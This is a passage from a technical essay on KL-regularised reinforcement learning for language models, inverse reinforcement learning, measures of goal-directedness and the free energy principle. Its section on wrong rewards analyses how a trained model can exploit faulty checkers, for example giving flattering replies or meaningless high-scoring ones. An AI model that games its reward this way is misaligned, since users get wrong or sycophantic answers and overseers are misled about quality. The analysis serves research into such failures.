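p(y) = τ p0(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example of a correct answer with original probability 0.1, this gives 0.585 at τ = 0.5, where the intended objective gives 0.451, and 0.911 at τ = 0.1, where the intended objective gives 0.9996. An engineer who tunes τ by trial and error may not notice the difference, but formulas that relate τ to a success rate will give the wrong answer.

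The formula also shows that a forward KL penalty need not preserve variety. The probabilities of the two correct solutions still have a ratio of 9 to 1, because their rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues make the more general point that penalising forward KL from the original model is different from minimising forward KL to a target. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared the two penalties on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that reverse KL worked better, probably because the forward penalty kept the answers more random than was useful.

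A further error arises in replies with many tokens, because programs often add up a separate loss for each token and so ignore how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. Tang and Munos show that, with K3, the resulting gradient is not the gradient of any divergence between distributions over whole replies. When the samples come from an older version of the model, none of the four arrangements gives an unbiased gradient. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, work out how to weight the samples in that case.

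### Training with no penalty

Some developers set τ to zero, so that training simply maximises expected reward. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites four works from 2025 that improved models this way, and three large-scale training recipes, including DeepSeek-R1 and one from 2026, that kept the penalty. These examples show that both practices are current, but not which is more common. The choice seems to depend partly on the reward. According to Mittal and colleagues, researchers have been most interested in the penalty for tasks without a reliable checker, where a model can exploit flaws in the reward. Dymetman cites two works that advocate dropping it for long chains of reasoning, on the grounds that it is too conservative.

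In Mittal and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, models with a smaller τ scored higher and trained more stably. They also tried the opposite extreme, rewarding only an answer's log-probability under the original model, which trains the model to give the answers that were already most likely. On one set of problems, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 63.5 per cent under this reward, then fell to 19.6 per cent as it drifted towards very short answers. With correctness as the only reward, it finished at 66.9 per cent.

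Korbak and colleagues attributed the success of RLHF to minimising a divergence. They had observed that maximising reward without a KL term degrades a model, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. The evidence above weakens their argument by showing that maximising expected reward alone can also work well on tasks with a checker. It doesn't address their concern about variety, because the scores are for a single attempt per question, and a model could earn them while giving the same solution every time.

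### When the reward is wrong

The KL penalty limits how far the model moves from p0, so it protects best against faults in the checker that the original model rarely triggers. In the earlier example, the correct answer has original probability 0.1 and reward 1. If the checker mistakenly gives the same reward to a meaningless reply with original probability one in a million, that reply stays 100,000 times rarer than the correct answer at every positive τ, because the two rewards are equal.

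The penalty gives no such protection when the original model often produces an answer that the checker wrongly accepts. If a popular misconception has original probability 0.3 and the checker accepts it, the trained model will give the misconception three times as often as the correct answer. At τ = 0.1 it will be wrong about 75 per cent of the time while receiving nearly the maximum reward. Reward models may have this kind of fault if, for example, the people who compare replies tend to favour flattering ones and the original model already flatters.

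A large enough reward can also make a rare reply common. Suppose a reward model gives the correct answer a score of 1 and the meaningless one-in-a-million reply a score of 2. At τ = 0.1, the extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of the meaningless reply relative to the correct answer by 22,026, and the meaningless reply appears about 18 per cent of the time. With a score of 2.5, it appears 97 per cent of the time.

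The extreme case is the heavy-tail result of Kwa and colleagues (2024), which concerns rewards whose errors are occasionally enormous. Write the score of a reply as its true utility plus an error, and suppose that under the original model the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². Now change the model slightly. In 999 cases out of 1,000 it replies as before, and in the remaining case it gives a reply whose error exceeds one million. Such replies have original probability 10⁻¹², so the KL divergence is at most

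0.001 × log 10¹² = 0.028 nats.

The expected score still rises by at least about 1,000, although almost all replies are unchanged and therefore no more useful. Raising the threshold and altering a smaller share of replies can make the score arbitrarily high and the divergence arbitrarily small. The objective then has no maximum at any τ, and Z is infinite.

This can't happen if the errors are normally distributed. A divergence of K nats can then raise the average error by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is 0.24 for 0.028 nats. If true utility and error are also independent and equally spread, the target raises both by the same amount, so half of the gain in score is a gain in true utility at every τ. The whole gain is proportional to the square root of the divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention that Bai and colleagues observed roughly this relationship during RLHF, and say the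 Bayesian view has yet to explain it. Normally distributed rewards would explain it, but would still leave open how the reward model behaves in the far tail.

If a real system limits the length of replies, it has finitely many possible replies, so the highest score is finite too. That score's size matters relative to τ times the log of the reply's rarity. Capping the score at 10 would limit the gain from the altered replies above to about 0.01. A checker that gives only 0 or 1 already caps the score at 1, but a cap doesn't help with common errors.

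*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes an experimental finding that, at the same KL divergence from the original model, an explicit KL penalty raised the score from the learned reward model but not the true reward. Stopping training at a chosen divergence did about as well. The penalty may therefore control how much the model changes without making the changes better.

The trained model can also produce harmful replies that the reward model correctly scores as bad. The target makes them rarer but never removes them, and training may not reach the target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that the usual methods directly lower the probability of a bad reply only when the model produces it during training. Training therefore rarely corrects a reply that appears once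 in a million samples, but a service with billions of queries would still give it thousands of times.

The proposed remedy trains a second model to find low-reward replies and then lowers the probability of those replies in the first model. In a test with a small language model, one prompt and two-token replies, the usual methods quickly reduced the probability of offensive output and then nearly stopped reducing it. The new method continued to reduce it, with almost the same average reward. It needs about twice as many samples for each update because the second model has to generate replies too.

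## Inferring goals from behaviour, and when the description has content

Developers know the reward they train a model on, but not necessarily what the trained model will pursue. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, a theory that predicted an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance. Without such a theory, an observer can infer a utility function from the agent's behaviour. Economists and psychologists face the same problem when they study people.

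### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward or utility function from behaviour. Behaviour alone never determines which function the agent has. For example, a constant utility function fits any agent, because it makes every action optimal. The observer therefore has to assume something about how utility leads to action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart et al., 2008) assumes that the agent follows a Boltzmann distribution over trajectories.

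Suppose a driver has three routes to work, which take 20, 25 and 30 minutes, and uses them on 65, 25 and 10 per cent of mornings. The observer first lists the features that might matter to the driver, here only the duration, and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of them. The observer then picks the highest-entropy distribution over routes that has the observed average duration of 22.25 minutes, because it adds the fewest assumptions. This is a Boltzmann distribution, as in the example of the lost record.

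Minimising cross-entropy gives the same answer. If the features are f_i and their weights are w_i, the cross-entropy between the observed routes and the model is

log Z(w) − Σ w_i × (observed average of f_i).

The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to w_i is the model's average of f_i minus the observed average, so it is lowest when the two averages agree. For the driver, this happens when each extra minute lowers βU by 0.188. As with any softmax, the data determine only the product βU, not U itself. The model then predicts that the driver takes the three routes on 64.9, 25.3 and 9.9 per cent of mornings, and would use a new 22-minute route 0.69 times as often as the 20-minute one.

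In a random environment, the 2008 method approximates the probability of a trajectory by multiplying its probability under the dynamics by the exponential of its reward, then rescaling. This gives the same distribution as conditioning on success, so it has the same optimistic bias towards gambles. In the earlier choice between a sure reward and a lottery, a person who follows a softmax over expected utilities at β = 1 plays the lottery 37.8 per cent of the time. An observer who knows the payoffs and uses the 2008 model to fit only β to many such trajectories would estimate it at about 0.02 and conclude that the person chooses almost at random. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) solved this problem with causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices. The model is then the softmax policy from the soft Bellman equations, and the observer recovers β = 1.

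### People who are not Boltzmann-rational

A Boltzmann-rational driver makes a mistake less often the more utility it loses. Real people also make mistakes because of false beliefs. Suppose the driver wrongly thinks that roadworks have slowed the 20-minute route to 28 minutes. With the same dislike of travel, the driver now uses the three routes on 29, 51 and 20 per cent of mornings. An observer who doesn't know about the false belief would estimate the utility lost per minute at 0.027, about a seventh of its true value. If the observer also allowed for the driver liking some routes more than others, they would conclude that the driver enjoys the 25-minute one.

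People also repeat their mistakes. If a driver takes the slowest route with probability 0.1 each morning, independently of other mornings, they should take it on all five mornings of a working week only once in 100,000 weeks, but a driver who takes it out of habit may do so every week. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), Laidlaw and Dragan therefore put a probability distribution on whole policies instead of on separate actions. After a person makes a mistake a few times, their model predicts that the person will make it again. In a cooperative cooking game, it predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate people, and needed much less data.

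In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied which wrong assumptions still let an observer infer a suitable reward function. If the agent's most frequent action in every state is optimal, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can still infer a reward function with the right optimal policies, whatever form the agent's mistakes take. The driver with the false belief doesn't meet this condition, because the route that driver takes most often is not the fastest. The guarantee also fails if the observer is wrong about the environment's dynamics or about how heavily the agent discounts future rewards. In later work, they found that even mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

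### Whether the description can fail

With enough freedom, an observer can fit any behaviour perfectly. Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and define

U(s,a) = log π(a|s).

This is Ortega and Braun's conversion from probabilities to utilities, applied to actions. A softmax over these utilities at β = 1 reproduces π exactly. For a deterministic policy, assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else makes its behaviour optimal.

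Free energy offers the same freedom, because one can take a system's own distribution as the target, as Hafner and colleagues noted. Gottwald and Braun compare saying that a distribution minimises a variational free energy to saying that a number minimises an error such as (x − y)². The number 5 minimises (x − 5)², but we learn nothing about 5 from this. By this argument, anything can be called a utility maximiser or a free energy minimiser. For example, a stone on a hillside maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the stone's current position.

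The argument is correct if the utility function can depend on anything. The description has content when the observer restricts the utility function to a few variables before looking at the behaviour. In the Bradley–Terry example, utility depended only on the three outcomes, so the results of some comparisons predicted the results of others. If people's choices had contradicted the prediction, no utility function over these outcomes would have fitted them, although log π still would have.

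*Math for AI safety* translates a goal, given as a distribution g over observations, into the utility Σ log g(x_t), where x_t is the observation at time t. This form of utility also restricts behaviour, because the sum doesn't depend on the order of the observations. An agent that will pay to see A before B, when it could see B before A for free, has no utility function of this form.

Wentworth, whose post on description length linked utility to cross-entropy, proposes a restriction based on distance. He thinks most systems fit only short-sighted utility functions, which concern details close to the system in space and time. A system that carries out long-term plans must behave as if it maximised a utility function over things far away, which is a much stronger condition.

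A small decision tree shows why. An agent first goes left or right. On the left it can then choose the outcome labelled "best" or the one labelled "middle", and on the right "middle" or "worst". There are eight deterministic policies, and a utility function over single actions can explain all of them. Now let utility depend only on the final outcome, with no two outcomes equally good. An agent that would choose "best" on the left and "middle" on the right must prefer "best" to "middle" and "middle" to "worst", so it must first go left. An agent that would choose "middle" on the left and "worst" on the right has the opposite preferences, so it must first go right. This rules out two of the eight policies, because their first choice conflicts with the preferences implied by their later choices.

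An observer could look at a system's distant effects and then invent a code that gives them the shortest description, which would make the system an optimiser under that code. Limiting the observer to universal codes may not prevent this. Description lengths under any two universal codes differ by at most a fixed amount, which is moderate for codes that a physical system could use, but it can still exceed the length of the whole description when there is only one effect to describe. It is better to require the observer to choose the code, or the utility function, first and then test it in new situations. For example, a utility function that favours the stone's old place fails when someone moves the stone to another hillside, because the stone doesn't return. A utility function that favours low ground does better, until the stone stops behind a small ridge that an agent seeking low ground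 would have gone around.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this kind of test into a number. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is the improvement over chance that the best softmax policy for a given utility function achieves in predicting what the system does. For a single choice among n actions, it is

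MEG = max over β of Σ π(a) [log π_β(a) − log(1/n)],

where π is the system's actual policy and π_β(a) is proportional to exp(βU(a)). Rearranging the logarithms gives

MEG = KL(π‖uniform) − min over β of KL(π‖π_β).

The first term measures how far the behaviour departs from chance, and the second measures how much of that departure the utility function does not explain. The score for several decisions is the sum of their individual scores, averaged over the situations the system meets.

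In their example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and runs towards it with probability 0.8. Cheese has utility 1 and no cheese −1. The best β is log 2, or 0.693, at which the softmax policy also succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Its average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and so does a mouse that always runs away, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving the mouse that runs away a negative score instead.

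Because the observer fits β each time, doubling the utilities doesn't change the score. If β were fixed at 1, the choices of the mouse that always gets the cheese would have an average log-probability of −0.13 under the original utilities and −0.018 under the doubled ones, although both express the same preferences.

With only two actions of unequal utility, some β fits any policy, so MEG depends only on how predictable the mouse is. With more actions, the utility function may not fit the policy at any β. Suppose an agent can choose among outcomes with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and always takes the middle one. Its average utility is 1, the same as for random choice, so the best β is 0 and MEG is 0, although the agent is perfectly predictable. If the utilities were 0, 1 and 0, the same agent's MEG would be 1.099, the maximum.

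If the observer doesn't know which utility function to test, the computer can search all functions of some chosen variables for the one with the highest score. Suppose an action affects a later variable only through an earlier one, and the agent's information about the later variable also comes only through the earlier one. MacDermott and colleagues prove that, in this version, the agent's score for the earlier variable is then at least as high as its score for the later one. Under these conditions, an agent that appears goal-directed towards next week must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow, but the reverse need not hold. This result supports Wentworth's emphasis on distance.

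"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests MEG in CliffWorld, a grid where an agent must walk past a cliff to a goal while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. The goal gives a reward of 10, cliff squares −10 and all other squares −1. The first four policies in the table are optimal for goals of different sizes. The others sometimes act at random.

| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best utility found |
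|---|---:|---:|
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10 per cent random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 50 per cent random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90 per cent random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent pursued it deliberately. The score for the actual reward therefore mostly falls as the goal grows, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. The score for the best utility function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this well. In the first row, the best utility function found scores lower than the actual reward, which suggests that the search missed the optimum. MacDermott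 and colleagues warn that with a neural network their search gives only a lower bound.

The fall from 37.8 to 2.4 when only 10 per cent of actions are random is surprisingly large. This is probably because a single β has to fit every state. Suppose a mistake lowers utility by 1 in one state and by 10 in another, and the agent makes each mistake 5 per cent of the time. The best β is 0.42, and the softmax policy then makes the smaller mistake 40 per cent of the time. The agent scores 0.64 over the two states, compared with 1.39 for an agent that makes no mistakes. An agent that clearly pursues the goal can therefore get a low score because its mistakes don't follow the Boltzmann pattern.

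The choice of variables matters even more. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when it is measured with respect to its own actions, because the utility function can favour whatever the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. If the observer leaves out the variable the system's goal depends on, the score can be misleadingly low. The measure also requires running different policies in the environment, and it describes behaviour only in the situations the system actually encounters. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first actions take them to different places.

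Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. In one of their examples, the maze contains no cheese, so random wandering is as good as any other strategy. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it runs. In both cases, if every action leads to the same utility, the softmax policy is uniform at every β and the formula gives a score of 0. But that score doesn't show whether the mouse lacks the goal or only the opportunity to pursue it.

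Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how precisely to define a goal is more serious. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. In a maze with one piece of cheese, the utility functions for all three goals make the same predictions and get the same score. Different mazes could separate them, but an observer can always think of a finer distinction. They add that two mice competing for the cheese have to reason about each other, which quickly makes the calculation intractable. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. MacDermott and colleagues already accept much of this, since they interpret MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

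One could instead look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The experiment shows that reading raw weights can fail even in a simple case, but it doesn't rule out better methods of analysis.

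A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore compares a model's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than random. For example, suppose random actions would build a tower of 2 blocks and the model's abilities would allow 8. If it builds 5, its score is 0.5. A model that measures blocks badly can still score 1 if it fully uses the ability it has. The method requires knowing the task and the relevant abilities, so it can't detect a goal nobody thought to test.

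### The free energy principle

Active inference grew out of the free energy principle, a much broader claim about any system that keeps its form over time, from a bacterium to a brain. Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, state the principle as saying that any "thing" that reaches a nonequilibrium steady state behaves as if it performed an elementary kind of Bayesian inference. In such a state, energy or matter may flow through the system, but the long-run probabilities of its states stay the same.

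The first of the argument's two steps concerns surprisal, this literature's term for −log p(x), where p is the long-run distribution. Suppose air molecules push a grain of dust around in a bowl. In the long run, its position x has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the grain drifts towards the centre at a speed equal to its distance from the centre. The surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant, so its slope is x, and the drift is exactly minus that slope. On average, the grain therefore moves towards less surprising positions, which restates the fact that it spends most of its time near the centre. Other systems can also circulate among equally probable states, which leaves the surprisal unchanged.

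The second step divides the world into the inside of a thing, the outside, and a boundary called a Markov blanket. Given the state of the boundary, the inside and the outside are statistically independent. Each boundary state corresponds to an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. One can treat the average internal state as encoding a belief q about the outside. The variational free energy of this belief is the surprisal of the thing's states plus the KL divergence of q from the true conditional distribution. If that divergence is zero, lowering surprisal is the same as lowering free energy.

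In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl and colleagues (2020) found gaps in the original version of this argument. Different papers had defined the Markov blanket in non-equivalent ways, and a central result, the free energy lemma, is false as originally stated. They also concluded that the interpretation as Bayesian inference was not sufficiently justified, though they did not rule out the general idea.

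Two definitions of a boundary can disagree, because a boundary can block all direct influence between the outside and the inside without making them independent given its current value. In a chain of three quantities, the outside influences the boundary and the boundary influences the inside, with no other links. The outside drifts towards zero and each of the others drifts towards the one before it, all at the same rate and with independent noise of the same strength. In the long run, the outside and the inside have a correlation of about −0.04 when we hold the boundary's current value fixed. This is because the inside still reflects earlier values of the boundary, which carry information about the outside that the current value lacks.

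Friston and colleagues reply that some of the criticisms are correct but that none undermines the principle. They say it applies only when the outside doesn't directly drive the thing's internal and active states and the boundary makes inside and outside independent, with both conditions required. They grant that early papers didn't make this explicit, which they say makes much of the criticism understandable. They also accept that the divergence between q and the true distribution can be arbitrarily large, and they use that divergence to distinguish exact from approximate inference.

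The reply keeps the mathematics valid by applying it to fewer systems. The chain of three quantities persists indefinitely and has a boundary in the everyday sense, but the restricted principle does not cover it. Friston and colleagues can still speak of "anything that exists" only because they define a thing as something with a suitable Markov blanket. Lancelot Da Costa, a co-author of the reply, recalls in his thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), that as a student he came to see the principle as a physicist's intuition that still lacked rigorous foundations, despite considerable progress.

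Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues examined the free energy principle in linear systems and found an ambiguity in the equations for how a system's most probable state moves. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) discuss how this ambiguity arose in earlier papers, but argue that the critics misinterpret the relation between surprisal and variational free energy. They also credit the critique with improving researchers' understanding of what the principle covers.

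Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* that the principle is a tautology and so predicts nothing by itself. He likes some related ideas, such as the hypothesis that the human cortex learns by predicting its sensory inputs and correcting its errors. But every concrete claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without the principle. He also doubts that a principle covering bacteria can help much with questions about human curiosity or creativity, because those questions have no real counterpart in bacteria.

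Friston and colleagues partly agree with the first point. They describe the free energy principle on its own as "just a theoretical exercise" that becomes more interesting once someone writes down a generative model, a specific model of how hidden states produce observations. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) likewise defends the principle as a tool for modelling physical systems, against critics who accused its users of mistaking features of the model for features of the thing modelled. The paper replies that using the principle doesn't require that mistake.

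This defence is reasonable, but it moves the empirical content into the generative model. A researcher who chooses that model after seeing the behaviour can fit any behaviour, as with log π. A model with few parameters, fixed in advance, can fail to fit the behaviour, and researchers can compare its predictions with those of a rival model that does not use free energy.

*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* cites the DishBrain experiment as evidence that the principle is useful. Researchers connected human or rodent neurons in a dish to a simulation of the video game Pong. They applied ideas from active inference by giving the neurons predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss, and reported apparent learning within five minutes. The theory suggested an experiment that could have failed, but the prediction also depended on the assumption that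 neurons act to avoid unpredictable stimulation. If the neurons had not learned, the researchers could have given up that assumption and kept the principle.
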